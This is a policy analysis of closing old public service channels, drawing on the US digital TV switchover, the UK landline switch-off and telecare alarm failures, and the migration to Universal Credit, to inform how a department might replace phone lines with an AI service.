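Congress moved the analogue switch-off to 12 June 2009, allowed NTIA to replace expired coupons and added $650 million. NTIA cleared a backlog of more than four million coupons and began sending them by faster post. Next TV's *Top DTV Call Category Is Over Reception Issues* reports that 421 stations still switched off analogue on 17 February, the original date, and that 220 had already done so. Two days before the new date, GAO's *Ensuring an Effective Transition to Digital TV* (2009) found that 17% of the coupon funding was still available.

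The research company Nielsen measured how many homes were completely unready, meaning they had no working way to receive digital television. Its *800,000 homes have upgraded to DTV since June 12 transition* (2009) gives these percentages.

| Homes | 21 December 2008 | 15 February 2009 | 7 June 2009 | 28 June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| White | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
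| African American | 10.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Hispanic | 11.5 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Asian | 8.1 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Under 35 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Over 55 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

On the day of the switchover, NTIA estimated that 2.8 million homes were unready, down from 6.5 million in January. About 1.7 million still had no picture on 28 June, and by October the share of homes still affected had fallen to 0.5%.

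In the American switch to digital television, older households (over 55), whom almost everyone had worried about, were the best prepared. Multichannel News' *Nielsen* reported that minority and lower-income families were the least ready. An eligibility rule based on age, like the UK's, would have missed most of the American homes that lost their signal. Some younger households may not have minded much, since they could watch elsewhere, and Nielsen's figures do not show how many wanted television and couldn't get it. People over 75, whom the UK scheme served, may also have done worse than the average for everyone over 55 suggests.

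The relative gaps widened as fewer homes remained unready. An African American home was 1.6 times as likely as the average home to be unready in December, and 2.3 times as likely by the end of June. By then, the campaign aimed at everyone had reached most of the people it could.

### Is money the main obstacle?

Ministers like vouchers and devices because they can count them. If people stay on older channels because they can't afford to switch, vouchers and devices are also the right things to fund.

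Cost is plainly an obstacle for some people. The Berlin voucher was enough for more than 95% of the welfare recipients who got one, and lower-income Americans were among the last to convert to digital television. In the Ofcom Consumer Panel study, cost was a serious problem for a small number of people on low incomes, most of all in parts of Cumbria and the Borders where the free digital signal was poor. One mother of three on a low income signed up for expensive satellite television because repeated attempts to boost the free signal had failed.

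Most participants in that study did not expect going digital to cost much, and they preferred free advice to a free box. But all the participants had recently converted or planned to within a month, so the study left out anyone who had given up because of the price. Other evidence with less of that bias points the same way. Stirling records that Berlin offered converters, which cost about €100, for €8.50 a month, and hardly anyone took the offer. NTIA's partner charities told it that some Americans had used a coupon to buy a box and never connected it. Unused coupons are weaker evidence, because a household could request two, use one, and then buy a new television. In DSIT's survey, people gave a lack of skills as a reason for staying offline three times as often as cost.

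Money and help can partly replace each other, which makes them harder to compare. Participants over 75 told the Ofcom Consumer Panel researchers that they would consider paying more than they wanted to for a deal that included installation and someone to call afterwards. A well-off person with no helpful relatives can buy help, and a poor person with helpful relatives can often manage. People with neither money nor help are the most likely to be left on the older channel, and a voucher for equipment doesn't give them the help they also need.

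Hands-on help can also be cheap. NTIA gave grants of $2.7 million and $1.65 million to two national organisations, one for older people and one for civil rights, whose local groups helped more than 350,000 people apply for coupons, buy boxes or install them. If no further money followed, the help cost about $12 a person, less than a third of the value of one coupon. Many of them probably needed only ten minutes with a form, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of the hardest cases.

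### What to pay for when the new service is AI

People don't need a converter box to call an AI system from an ordinary phone, so equipment should take a smaller share of the budget than it did in the switch to digital television. Most of the money would pay for people's time.

**Connection.** The number should be free to call from any phone, because talking to an AI system about a claim may take much longer than using a recorded menu. For tasks that need a screen, some people will need cheaper data, or access to government sites that doesn't count against their data allowance.

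Devices matter mainly for sending documents and photographs. A scanner or tablet in a library would be enough for someone who needs it twice a year, but someone whose claim needs constant updating may need their own device.

Libraries and advice agencies already see many of the people who struggle. Their staff would need training on where the system tends to go wrong, a direct line to an official, and the claimant's legal permission to see what the system has recorded. These organisations also need funding, because if an AI system confuses a claimant who then goes to an advice charity for help, the department's costs fall and the charity's rise.

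**Interpreters.** AI translation is good enough for questions about opening hours. But in a disability claim, a mistranslated symptom can end up in the evidence without the claimant or the official noticing. A department could let the claimant use AI translation for most of the conversation and pay an interpreter to read the final record back to them.

Some cases will not fit the system even with a helper, so the budget has to include the time officials will spend on them.

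Help of this kind will seldom pay for itself in avoided calls. In the worked example from the start, 200,000 contacts a year remain on the phone line. If they come from 50,000 people, giving each person two hours with a helper at £30 an hour would cost £3 million. If half of those people then manage with the new service and account for half the contacts, the department avoids 100,000 calls a year. Each call costs £4.50 more than an automated contact, so the department saves £450,000 a year and would take nearly seven years to recover the cost of the help. Closing the line saves £10.9 million a year, so a finance ministry will want to treat the £3 million as the price of closure. But the £10.9 million also has to pay for another way to serve the other 25,000 people.

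The help also has to continue. A local shop installed a digital box for one woman in the Ofcom Consumer Panel study, but it was disconnected a week later when she had new carpets fitted. She couldn't reconnect it, so the shop sent someone back. Participants generally preferred continuing support to a single demonstration at home, partly because they expected to forget what they had learned. An AI service that changes its model or its questions every few months will unsettle people more often than this kind of household disruption does.

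### The UK's current programme

The UK's Digital Inclusion Action Plan, published in February 2025, was the government's first in a decade. It uses most of the same instruments on a much smaller scale. According to the government, the plan's main spending is an £11.9 million innovation fund, which has paid for 85 local projects in England and sent £1.47 million to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government estimates that 1.6 million people have no internet connection, so the fund comes to about £7 per person. The television scheme set aside about £86 for each eligible household. Because the fund is a trial of methods, the gap reflects how far the UK is from paying for a full changeover, not a fault in the projects.

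Some of the results are encouraging. In 13 communities, volunteers from the charity Age UK ran sessions for older people who were anxious about the internet, and almost all participants used their new skills on their own between sessions. But people who come to such sessions already want to learn, and the government has not published a comparison with similar people who had no help. The scheme that refurbishes government laptops had given away around 200 by June 2025. Companies and charities that signed a separate charter on reusing equipment donated about 22,200 devices in six months, nearly nine in ten of them mobile phones. Telecoms companies connected or supported more than a million people, but that total includes people who got cheaper tariffs, many of whom may already have been online.

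An independent evaluator was still assessing the fund's projects in March 2026. The Government Digital Service had found that many councils and charities ran effective schemes but struggled to keep them going and to track their long-term effects. A department would need to know whether such schemes last and what long-term effects they have before relying on them to replace a phone line. The published figures count grants, devices and people reached. A department would also want to know how many people completed a claim they could not have managed before.

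The programme is also paying for research into how people act online for someone else. The UK government acknowledges that many relatives and carers now do this by sharing passwords or leaving an account logged in, which invites fraud and mistakes. Proper delegated access could help people who will never use an AI system themselves but have someone who would use one for them, and it might be the cheapest item on the list.

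The plan commits departments to keeping phone lines, paper forms and face-to-face support where appropriate, and it sets no date for ending any of them, so people have little reason to ask for help now. The television switchover had a deadline, but Pumfrey observed that everyone waits until the last minute, and the UK's advice line needed 700 advisers at its peak. A department should hire and train its helpers before it sends letters announcing a closing date, because most of the people who need them will come in the final weeks.

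## Setting, moving and enforcing the closing date

People rush to switch in the final weeks before a closing date because they will lose something if they ignore it. Suppliers use the date to decide when to redesign their products, and a finance ministry uses it to work out when it can stop paying for two channels. But a date that arrives before the replacement works cuts people off. The UK's landline switch-off, which is due to finish on 31 January 2027, has both prompted people to act and cut some of them off.

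### How a date coordinates people, and where it fails

A closing date is most useful when several organisations are each waiting for the others to act. Many older and disabled people in the UK have a telecare alarm, a button that calls a monitoring centre over the phone line. An alarm maker gains little from designing a digital version while councils still buy the analogue one. Councils won't replace working alarms until digital ones are on sale, and a phone company cannot safely switch a line to digital until the alarm on it will work after the switch. If they all believe the closing date, each has a reason to start.

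The telecoms industry announced in November 2017 that it would retire the old analogue network, and it later aimed to finish by the end of 2025. Eight years was long notice, but it did not reach everyone who needed it. Digital Health's *Digital Switchover paused after personal alarms failed* (2024) reports that the alarm company Doro Care was already warning in 2019 that time was short. Which?'s *Lives potentially at risk as firms sell personal alarms that won't work* reported that, even after alarms had failed, firms were still selling older models that would not work reliably on digital lines. About 1.8 million UK households use a personal alarm.

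The closing date puts little pressure on shops that sell obsolete alarms, because customers discover the problem only after they have paid. Each sale also adds someone who depends on the old network. Banning the sale of equipment that needs the old network from a date before the closing date would have dealt with both problems.

A digital line can also carry ordinary calls while the alarm plugged into it fails to reach the monitoring centre. The fault can go unnoticed because the customer hears a dial tone and the phone company records the move as complete.

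### Three kinds of closing date

| Kind of date | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everyone can plan around it | It arrives whether or not the replacement works |
| Dependent on conditions | The old channel cannot close before the replacement is ready | Nobody knows when to act, and anyone who profits from the old channel gains if the condition stays unmet |
| Fixed, with stated grounds for delay | There is a date to plan around and an agreed way to move it | Vague grounds can justify any delay, or none |

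A fixed closing date works only if people believe it. If a government moves it repeatedly, as the UK government did with Universal Credit, people reasonably conclude that they can safely wait. Moving it late causes a different problem, because some organisations have already committed to the original date, like the American television stations that still switched off their analogue signals that day.

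The UK uses conditions for the next stage of its telecoms upgrade, the replacement of copper broadband with full fibre. Openreach, the BT-owned company that runs most of the country's lines and sells access to other providers, can change its wholesale copper prices at premises where full fibre is available, once ultrafast broadband covers enough of the surrounding area. Telecompaper's *Ofcom changes copper retirement threshold for Openreach* (2026) describes the regulator's latest revision of that rule. Without the check on individual premises, a threshold of, say, 75% of an area would expose the other quarter to higher prices with no full fibre to switch to.

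Making closure conditional suits the copper network because Openreach, which wants to close it, also builds its replacement and so can meet the condition by its own efforts. A condition that depends on users, such as closing a phone line once 95% of callers have stopped using it, gives a department a reason to drive callers away.

A service that sets a fixed closing date with stated grounds for delay needs to decide in advance what evidence counts, who judges it, by when they must decide, and how long the delay may last. The landline industry had a fixed date but worked out its grounds for delay under pressure, after people's alarms had stopped working.

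### Alarms that stopped working in 2022 and 2023

The worst failures came well before the closing date. Phone companies were moving customers in stages, so each household's effective deadline was the day its own provider switched its line.

Ofcom (2025) found that between August 2022 and December 2023, Virgin Media, one of the largest providers, did not properly identify and record customers with telecare alarms, so some got none of the extra support they needed. It also disconnected telecare customers who did not respond to its messages, although it knew the risks. Ofcom said this put thousands of vulnerable customers at direct risk of harm, because their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while the line was off.

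BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reports that neither Ofcom nor the company gave an exact figure for how many telecare customers were cut off. Virgin Media later contacted the 42,991 telecare customers it had identified by then to support them through the move, but that is not the number it had cut off. Ofcom fined it £23.8 million after a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling, which implies a starting figure of £34 million.

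The risk was already known. The government's *Telecare stakeholder action plan* (2023), updated that August, shows that BT had agreed to keep telecare users out of its bulk moves until March 2024, though this covered only the users it knew about. The health department had been collecting results from tests of analogue alarms on digital networks, but had not yet published them a year after the start of the period Ofcom investigated.

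### What is known about the two deaths

Two Virgin Media customers whose alarms had stopped working died in 2023. One died in June, six to eight days after their device failed, and the other in November, four to six days after theirs did. The dates come from a Freedom of Information request by the Financial Times, summarised in Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover*.

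Accounts differ in how closely they link the deaths to the alarms. TSA (2025), the telecare industry's trade body, said the issues behind Ofcom's fine "link back to" the two deaths. A reader commenting on an ISPreview article wrote that the provider's failings had led to several deaths.

No authority has formally linked the deaths to the failed devices or to the landline switch. The government said it was "shocked and saddened", but the technology department said it had no record showing whether the failed alarms had been "a significant contributing factor or cause of death". Virgin Media O2, the parent company, said it had not supplied the alarms, both people had underlying health conditions, and it had no reason to believe the disconnection played any part.

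Ofcom does not settle the question either. Its *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023), a case page last updated in January 2026, refers to "serious incidents" and does not mention deaths. Ofcom also made no finding on whether Virgin Media had broken a separate rule on uninterrupted access to emergency services, because it prioritised the rules on vulnerable customers.

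The published dates show that both people spent their last days without an alarm they had reason to rely on. That was enough reason to stop the forced moves, even though the dates don't show whether either person tried to call for help.

### The pause, the safeguards and the new date

Virgin Media reported serious incidents to Ofcom in November and December 2023, about five months after the first death, and then paused its moves. BT joined an industry-wide pause, which Baker's *Digital Voice* describes as covering all moves that customers had not chosen where there was any risk that telecare would stop working. The largest companies signed a government charter on 18 December, and seven more providers made the same commitments in March 2024.

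At first the closing date stayed at the end of 2025, so each month of the pause left less time for the hardest moves. That would have pushed providers to rush the customers they had just stopped rushing. In May 2024 BT postponed the date by 13 months, to 31 January 2027. Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines* reported that BT did this to deal with telecare users properly. The change came 19 months before the original date, early enough for suppliers to adjust.

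The safeguards work at several points in a move:

- The *Telecoms modernisation non-voluntary migration checklist* commits companies to contact customers well in advance, wherever possible in at least two ways. The message gives the proposed date and asks the customer to confirm whether they use telecare. Companies also promise to make exhaustive efforts to agree data sharing with every local authority that serves their customers.
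- An engineer finds the alarm and makes a test call on the old line before changing anything, according to the Office of the Telecommunications Adjudicator's *On the Day Process*. If the new broadband or phone service does not work, the engineer puts the customer back on the old one.
- Landline providers offer vulnerable customers a free battery. The old network powered the phone from the exchange, but a digital line stops working in a power cut.

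The engineer can't reverse a failed move after the closing date, because the old network will no longer be running. This is a good reason to finish the riskiest moves early, while much of that network remains.

Some safeguards arrived late. The national campaign asking telecare users to identify themselves began in June 2025, when phone providers had already moved more than two thirds of landlines. The government's announcement, *Telecare users and their loved ones across the UK urged to speak*, called the campaign the final layer of protection. Many telecare users live in sheltered flats run by housing providers. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for housing providers in England on protecting these users, *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026), appeared on 8 October 2026, less than four months before the closing date.

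### Ofcom's findings on BT

BT had better procedures than Virgin Media, but its staff could still wrongly record whether a customer used telecare. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users during digital phone*, reports that Ofcom raised this concern in February 2026 about a campaign in which BT phoned customers to move them to digital lines. Ofcom also found that BT might restore the service late or inconsistently if an alarm stopped working after the move, and that BT's published policy on vulnerable customers was not clear enough.

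Ofcom described what could go wrong but did not report any actual harm. Still, the first of these errors is easy to make, because a customer who wears a pendant alarm may not know that it counts as telecare, and a member of staff with a list of calls to get through may not ask twice.

Small error rates matter at this scale. If 1.8 million of the UK's roughly 28 million households have an alarm, a random 100,000 households would include about 6,400 with one. If staff missed one user in twenty, about 320 people would move without the protection meant for them. The one in twenty is only an illustration, since no published figure exists. The number would be higher if the households still on old lines in 2026 include a larger share of alarm users, which they probably do.

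BT added system alerts, better training and further checks after each move. Ofcom closed the case in September, when BT had made most of the changes and was due to finish the rest by the end of November. Meanwhile, the number of old lines across all providers had fallen by about a million since April. The number of customers on those lines who went through BT's flawed check is not public.

### Doubling the price of the old lines

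Openreach also used its prices to speed up the move off old lines. It sells lines to phone companies, not to households. It announced that the wholesale price of old lines would double by October 2026, and it cut the price of the modern alternatives.

The rise was aimed at phone companies that had no reason to hurry. Richard Tang, who runs the provider Zen Internet, said some had been slow partly because they were "still making good margins" on the old products. He thought the increase "made a difference", according to ISPreview UK's *Openreach Says No BIG BANG in Jan 2027 When UK Analogue Phones* (2026), which summarises his interview of Openreach's Juliette Scott. Zen had cut its own old lines from about 100,000 to 18,000 by June.

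Openreach's count of UK analogue phone lines yet to move to digital fell from 1.5 million in July (ISPreview UK, *Openreach Warn 1.5 million UK Analogue Phone Lines Yet to Make Digital*, 2026) to 1 million in the latest figure (Jackson, *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital*, 2026).

| Date | Old lines left | Average moved per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
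| Start of the programme | Over 16 million | |
| April 2026 | 2.5 million | |
| June 2026 | 1.9 million | About 300,000 |
| End of July 2026 | 1.5 million | About 240,000 |
| End of October 2026 | 1.09 million | About 140,000 |

Providers moved lines fastest in the months before the full increase. This is consistent with Tang's account, but also with providers moving the easy cases first. We cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right, because every provider faced the same price and deadline. Openreach could have created a comparison by raising prices in some regions a few months before others.

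A wholesale price rise puts pressure on the provider, which can help its customers move. A customer who has never opened her provider's letters is unaffected unless the provider passes the increase on to her. But providers are free to do that, and if they do, the people who find it hardest to move pay the most.

### Whether to delay again

In June, Openreach expected some lines to remain on 31 January, probably in the high tens of thousands. At October's pace, about 670,000 would remain. Getting below 100,000 would require moving about 330,000 lines a month, more than twice the recent rate. A last-minute rush may narrow that gap, but Openreach says the remaining lines are among the most complex.

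The count also leaves out people whose lines run on other companies' equipment. Sky and TalkTalk, for example, have put their own equipment in exchanges, and those lines can continue after January. Virgin Media has its own analogue network to close.

The main argument for another delay is that people and organisations may not be ready. BT's last corrections were due only two months before the closing date, and housing providers have had their guidance for less than two months. About 300,000 of the remaining lines serve business premises, down from 350,000 in July and more than half a million in February. Some of them connect fire alarm panels, door entry systems and lift emergency phones, including phones in sheltered flats that older residents may need if they are trapped. Large organisations may also have lines nobody has recorded.

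The condition of the old network is an argument against delay. The government's guidance, *Moving landlines to digital technologies*, reports that incidents on it rose by 45% in 2024 and that it had more than 2,600 major incidents in 2024/25, or about seven a day. Suppliers no longer make spare parts, so engineers take them from sections that have already closed. Scott said that staying on the old network had become more worrying than leaving it.

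Those figures count incidents, not the people affected, and each exchange fault now affects fewer customers. Telecare users need to know how often alarms fail on old lines compared with new ones, but no such comparison has been published. Still, an old line can fail at any hour without warning, whereas during a planned move an engineer is in the room making a test call. Another postponement would also reward the providers that had waited.

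A rough test covers both sides. Delaying by a month is worthwhile if

s × L > C + H

where s is the number of people the extra month saves from being stranded, L is the average loss each would suffer, C is the cost of keeping the old channel open for the month, and H is the harm the old channel does by failing while people still depend on it. On the landline network H is large and rising. And s is more than zero only if someone uses the month to find and help people, since a delay in which nothing changes merely moves the harm.

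The evidence supports keeping the date for households, mainly because Openreach will move them over time to a temporary basic phone line instead of cutting them all off on the day. The case for keeping the date is weaker for business lines. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, reported that they would not get the same protection, and Openreach plans to cut ISDN lines, an older digital type that businesses use, from 1 February. A better rule would depend on what each line is used for, regardless of who pays the bill.

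### When the replacement is closing too

An alarm that uses the mobile network needs no landline, but some of these alarms connect over 2G or 3G, which the mobile operators are also retiring. Digital Health reported that telehealth products relying on those networks would also stop working, but wrongly attributed this to the landline switchover. The mobile operators made separate decisions to close the networks and have their own charter for closing 2G, according to the government's *Telecommunications Modernisation* page.

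Someone who replaces a landline alarm with a 2G one will therefore lose their alarm again when the 2G network closes. The second loss may be worse, because the council believes it has already dealt with this person and has taken them off its list. Suppose a new alarm costs £200 to buy and fit. That is £20 a year if it lasts ten years, but about £67 a year if its network closes after three, and the council also has to find the person again.

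Homes without broadband face something similar. Some providers moved them to an interim landline service that lasts until a digital replacement is available, or until 2030 at the latest. Openreach expects to close most of its roughly 4,600 older exchanges after 2030. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but an 80-year-old could face three changes before turning 85.

The government now publishes a single timeline of landline and mobile closures, an obvious and inexpensive remedy for uncoordinated closures. Departments adopting AI have no such list. A benefits agency might close its phone line assuming callers can use a local office, while its own property team plans to give up the lease. It might send people to the library computers just as the council cuts the library's hours. Before announcing a closing date, a department should name the alternative for each group that still phones and get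 written confirmation from the provider that it will remain available for, say, five years.

### Grounds for delaying an AI service's closing date

In the test above, H is close to zero for a staffed phone line because it isn't running out of spare parts, so the decision depends on s × L and C. In the worked example from the start, keeping the line open costs £10.9 million a year, or about £908,000 a month. If a stranded person loses £6,000, the figure used earlier for a wrongly ended disability benefit, a month's delay covers its cost if it keeps 152 people from being stranded. If the loss is £300, the number is about 3,000.

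That makes delay much easier to justify than it was for landlines, and also easier to abuse. A department could always wait for next spring's model. Good grounds are ones that a delay can fix and that an outsider can check:

- One group of users, such as people who need an interpreter, still gets a wrong or late result from the AI system more often than from officials on similar cases.
- The supplier has replaced the model since the last test with those users.
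- People who have asked for help to move are still waiting for it.
- The alternative that the department named for some callers is closing or has closed.
- Too many people on the list of past callers are unaccounted for.

Low use of the new service is a weaker reason to delay the closing date, because people who are comfortable with the phone will keep phoning until the line closes, as television viewers kept their old sets. A promise of future improvement justifies a delay only if the department knows which failures the improvement will remove. If a second delay would not reduce the number of people who cannot use the new service, those people need a permanent alternative.

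If the phone line runs on a computer system at the end of its life, H returns and the landline reasoning applies. A channel can also fail because its staff leave. Once officials hear that their phone line will close next March, many will look for other jobs, and the best trained may find them first. The US Social Security Administration's experience suggests that training a replacement can take two years. By the time the evidence supports a delay, the department may have too few people left to run the line.

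Grounds for delay are therefore of little use unless the department pays to keep the staff and building it would need to stay open. It can offer staff a bonus for staying until after the latest possible closing date, and leave the building's lease running until then. It also has to set a deadline for deciding whether to delay, which should fall before it gives staff notice.

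## What happens to people who do not respond

Even if a department sets a sensible closing date and gives long notice, some people may not have responded by that date. Some never open the letter, and others read it and think it was meant for somebody else. The department has to decide in advance what will happen to these people, and it has three defaults to choose from.

| Default | What happens to someone who does nothing | What can go wrong | Where it fits best |
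|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transfer | The department moves them, using records it already has | Old or missing data leads to the wrong payment or the wrong conditions | The records are current and the new service needs little else |
| Continuation | They stay on the old system | The department pays for both, and the person may miss better terms | Few people remain, or nobody knows enough to move them safely |
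| Loss unless they apply | The service stops | People who still qualify go without | The department cannot tell who still qualifies, and a gap does little harm |

Viewers who ignored the television switchover lost their picture, and Virgin Media disconnected telecare customers who did not answer its messages. The UK government took the same approach to benefits, which people need far more than television. When it moved the last claimants of six older benefits to Universal Credit, those who did not act would lose their payments.

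### Fifteen years of changing dates

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, a monthly payment for working-age people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. Universal Credit replaced several benefits, including tax credits, which topped up low earnings and helped with the cost of children; Housing Benefit; and the income-related part of Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), for people whose health limits their work.

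In 2010 the department planned to move eight million households to Universal Credit by 2017. It had to restart the project in 2013, and finished "the better part of nine years late", according to Timmins's *From disaster to completion* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024) lists successive later targets of March 2022, September 2024 and March 2025. In late 2022 the government put off moving ESA claimants until 2028, to save nearly £1 billion.

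That delay left people on ESA by default, and the saving came at claimants' expense. The department estimated that 51% of ESA claimants would be better off on Universal Credit, by about £130 a month on average. With 600,000 people due to move, roughly 300,000 were missing out on an average of about £1,560 a year each. They could have chosen to switch, but anyone who ended up with less would have had no top-up. The government later brought the date forward to March 2026 (Which?, *DWP legacy benefits due to end by March 2026*).

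### The notice and the deadline

Many people moved before they had to, either by choice or because a change in their lives, such as a new job, ended their old claim. The rest went through managed migration. The department tested its letters on small groups in 2022, began sending them to tax credit claimants in large numbers in April 2023, and extended them to people on other benefits from April 2024.

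| Time since the notice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | A letter gave the person three months to claim Universal Credit and listed places to get help |
| Week 7 | A reminder letter, if there was no claim yet |
| Week 10 | A reminder by text message |
| Week 12 | Phone calls and sometimes a home visit, for certain groups |
| Three months | The deadline, after which the old benefit stopped |
| Four months | The last day on which a late claim could still qualify for the top-up |

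DWP's *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2025) reports that 15% of people sent a notice by May 2025 got one reminder and 65% got more than one, so about four in five had not claimed after seven weeks. Claimants with a good reason could get more time if they asked before the deadline.

The extra month helped people who noticed only when the money stopped. If they claimed within that month, the department backdated the new award to the day the old one ended. *Beneath the trends* (2024), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found that more than 50,000 people had missed the deadline and claimed soon afterwards. But the department had no power to extend a deadline once it had passed or to restart the old benefit.

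Making a claim was also irreversible. Submitting the form ended the old benefit before the department had checked the person's identity or approved the new award. The first payment came five weeks after the claim. The department's own older benefits and Housing Benefit continued for two weeks, leaving a gap of about three. Claimants could ask for an advance, but had to repay it from later payments.

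### Transitional protection

Some people were entitled to less on Universal Credit than on their old benefits. For them the department added a top-up called transitional protection. At the moment of moving, it was

top-up = old entitlement − Universal Credit entitlement

if that came to more than zero. The department could also disregard savings that would otherwise have ruled a household out.

The top-up shrinks whenever the Universal Credit award rises, so the household's total stays the same. A household that got £900 a month before and qualifies for £800 now starts with a top-up of £100. If benefit rates rise by 3% a year, the award reaches £824 after one year and the top-up falls to £76. After four years the award is £900 and the top-up is gone. If prices have also risen by 3% a year, the household's £900 then buys what £800 bought at the start. A change of circumstances can end the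 top-up sooner.

This is a reasonable way to give people time to adjust, though it protects them only on the day they move. UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026) records a minister's answer, given that October, that the department had not assessed how many people may be worse off in real terms after moving.

Anyone who had not claimed by the end of the final month lost the top-up altogether. In the National Audit Office's figures, 41% of ESA claimants would have been worse off on Universal Credit without it, by an average of about £217 a month. Claiming five weeks after the deadline instead of three could cost someone in that group around £2,600 in the first year.

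The lack of a way back also affected people whose old benefit the department had ended by mistake. If they claimed Universal Credit to get by, they could not return to the old benefit even after winning an appeal, and even if Universal Credit paid less. Timms (2026), the minister for social security, announced a compensation scheme for them in May, six years after the court ruling that prompted it.

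### How many people lost their old benefit

DWP's *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2026) gives the totals from July 2022 to the end of March 2026.

| | People | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a notice | 2,353,319 | 1,822,374 |
| Claimed Universal Credit | 1,992,161 | 1,580,239 |
| Did not claim, and lost the old benefit | 360,030 | 241,064 |
| Still in progress | 1,131 | 1,073 |

Some press reports called the 360,030 adult claimants "households", which overstates the number of households by half. The gap of about 531,000 between the two totals for notices matches the number of couples, so the count leaves out children.

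By the same subtraction, about 119,000 of the 241,000 households that did not claim were couples. Roughly 22% of couples lost their old benefit, compared with 9% of single claimants. Many of the couples had a wage as well as tax credits, so a difference in need probably explains much of the gap.

The department had assumed that only 3% of households would not move, or about 55,000 of those eventually sent a notice. By December 2023, according to the National Audit Office, 31,500 of the 148,700 cases it had closed (21%) had ended without a claim. Nearly all were tax credit cases. The department was reassured by receiving few complaints, but people who have misunderstood a letter, or think they no longer qualify, have no reason to complain. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that March, the chair said that DWP "does not really have a handle on why that is".

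In November 2023 the department had revised its forecast of the share who would not claim to 26% for households with tax credits only and 4% for everyone else. The revised forecast proved much more accurate. By the end, 30% of the tax-credit-only households had not claimed. Subtracting them from the totals shows that about 46,000 of the 1.17 million other households, or 3.9%, had not claimed either.

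The department started with tax credit claimants because it expected their cases to be straightforward. The cases were easy to process, but the claimants had the least to lose by ignoring the letter, so the first results looked worse than those of the programme as a whole. A department that starts with its simplest cases can overestimate or underestimate how the rest of the programme will go, depending on whether it measures how many people succeed or how many reply.

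### Who was stranded

People who let a benefit lapse because they no longer need it are not stranded. DWP's *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* (2026) is the best evidence on how many people were stranded when they lost tax credits. It covers 651,000 households that received tax credits but none of the other four benefits that Universal Credit is replacing, such as Housing Benefit. About 195,000 of them did not claim Universal Credit.

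The size of the old award mattered most to whether households claimed. Those receiving £6,000 or more a year were more likely to claim than those receiving up to £2,000, and the likelihood kept rising with the award. Only 51% of those with Working Tax Credit alone claimed, compared with 74% of those with both Working Tax Credit and Child Tax Credit. This is consistent with many people deciding that the money wasn't worth the trouble of claiming.

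Claim rates also fell with age. They were 77% where the eldest adult was aged 25 to 34, 61% at 60 to 65 and 46% over 65. Age itself explains little of this, since households aged 60 to 65 were more likely to claim once the analysts allowed for award size, self-employment and other differences. Universal Credit is also a working-age benefit, so some of the oldest adults had probably reached pension age or were close to it.

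The department commissioned a survey of people who had not claimed, who could give several reasons.

| Reason for not claiming | Share |
|---|---|
| The process seemed too much effort | 30% |
| Did not know whether they would be eligible | 28% |
| Frustrated at having to move | 27% |
| Earned too much | 26% |
| Did not want to go to the Jobcentre | 25% |
| Expected the department to move them automatically | 19% |
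| Worried about being worse off | 17% |
| Had difficulty with the website | 12% |

Some of these people were right to give up the benefit. In the survey, 70% thought they were unlikely to claim in future, and two of the four groups identified in follow-up interviews felt financially secure. The other two were struggling. One group had tried to claim but got stuck on the website or the documents, and the other distrusted the system and believed they did not qualify.

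Nobody checked whether the people who believed they "earned too much" were right. The size of a household's old award is also a poor guide to what it gave up. A third of the households that moved and received an award got help with housing costs that they had not been receiving before, typically £490 a month. That is £5,880 a year, almost as much as the median tax credit award of £6,150. A family with a small tax credit payment could therefore have missed out on a much larger one without knowing it.

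By June 2025, about 17,000 of the households that had not claimed were on Universal Credit, or 10% by the department's rounding. Around 5,800 of them joined within two months of their window closing. These households had been receiving a median of £6,940 a year, or about £580 a month, and half had more than two children. Most were probably entitled all along, since their circumstances are unlikely to have changed much so quickly. The other 11,550 joined later, and some had since lost a job or fallen ill.

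The records suggest that at least about 5,800 households were stranded, but they give no useful maximum because they don't show how many of the remaining 178,000 would have qualified. Survey answers about hardship can't show this either. Among respondents, 61% had cut their spending, 28% had used a credit card or overdraft, and 10% had missed bills or rent, but a household whose earnings really had put it over the limit would also have had to cut back.

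Households with a disabled adult or child were more likely to claim, but about 31,600 of them did not. The department could have picked a few hundred of those households at random, worked out what each would have received, and reported the share that lost money they were entitled to.

The official totals of claims also include households that may never have received Universal Credit. Of the 455,200 tax credit households that claimed, 434,340 had appeared on the Universal Credit caseload by June 2025. The other 20,860 had given up their tax credits and, as far as the records show, received no Universal Credit in their place. Some will not have qualified, and others may have failed an identity check or missed an appointment.

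Advisers worry more about the 46,000 households that lost other benefits. This was a 4% loss, compared with 30%, but many of these people were relying on the payment for rent or food.

### Help for sick and disabled claimants

The department gave most help to ESA claimants, who could be too ill to deal with a letter. From week 12, those who had not claimed entered the Enhanced Support Journey. Staff texted them, phoned up to three times, and could arrange a home visit and extend the deadline. If that failed, staff could pass the case to a complex case coach, an official who investigated before the department stopped their payments.

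Of the people sent notices between July 2024 and May 2025, 39% (223,424) entered this process. About 14% of them were referred for a home visit, and 21% went to a complex case coach. Half of the home visits proved unnecessary. DWP's *220,000 vulnerable customers given personalised support to move to Universal Credit* reports a 40% success rate for the phone calls.

The claim rate was 97%, and 94% among people who received only ESA. The department credits the support, which is plausible because the calls and visits reached people who had ignored two reminders. But ESA claimants also had a much stronger reason to claim than families with a small tax credit, and nobody compared them with similar people who did not get this support.

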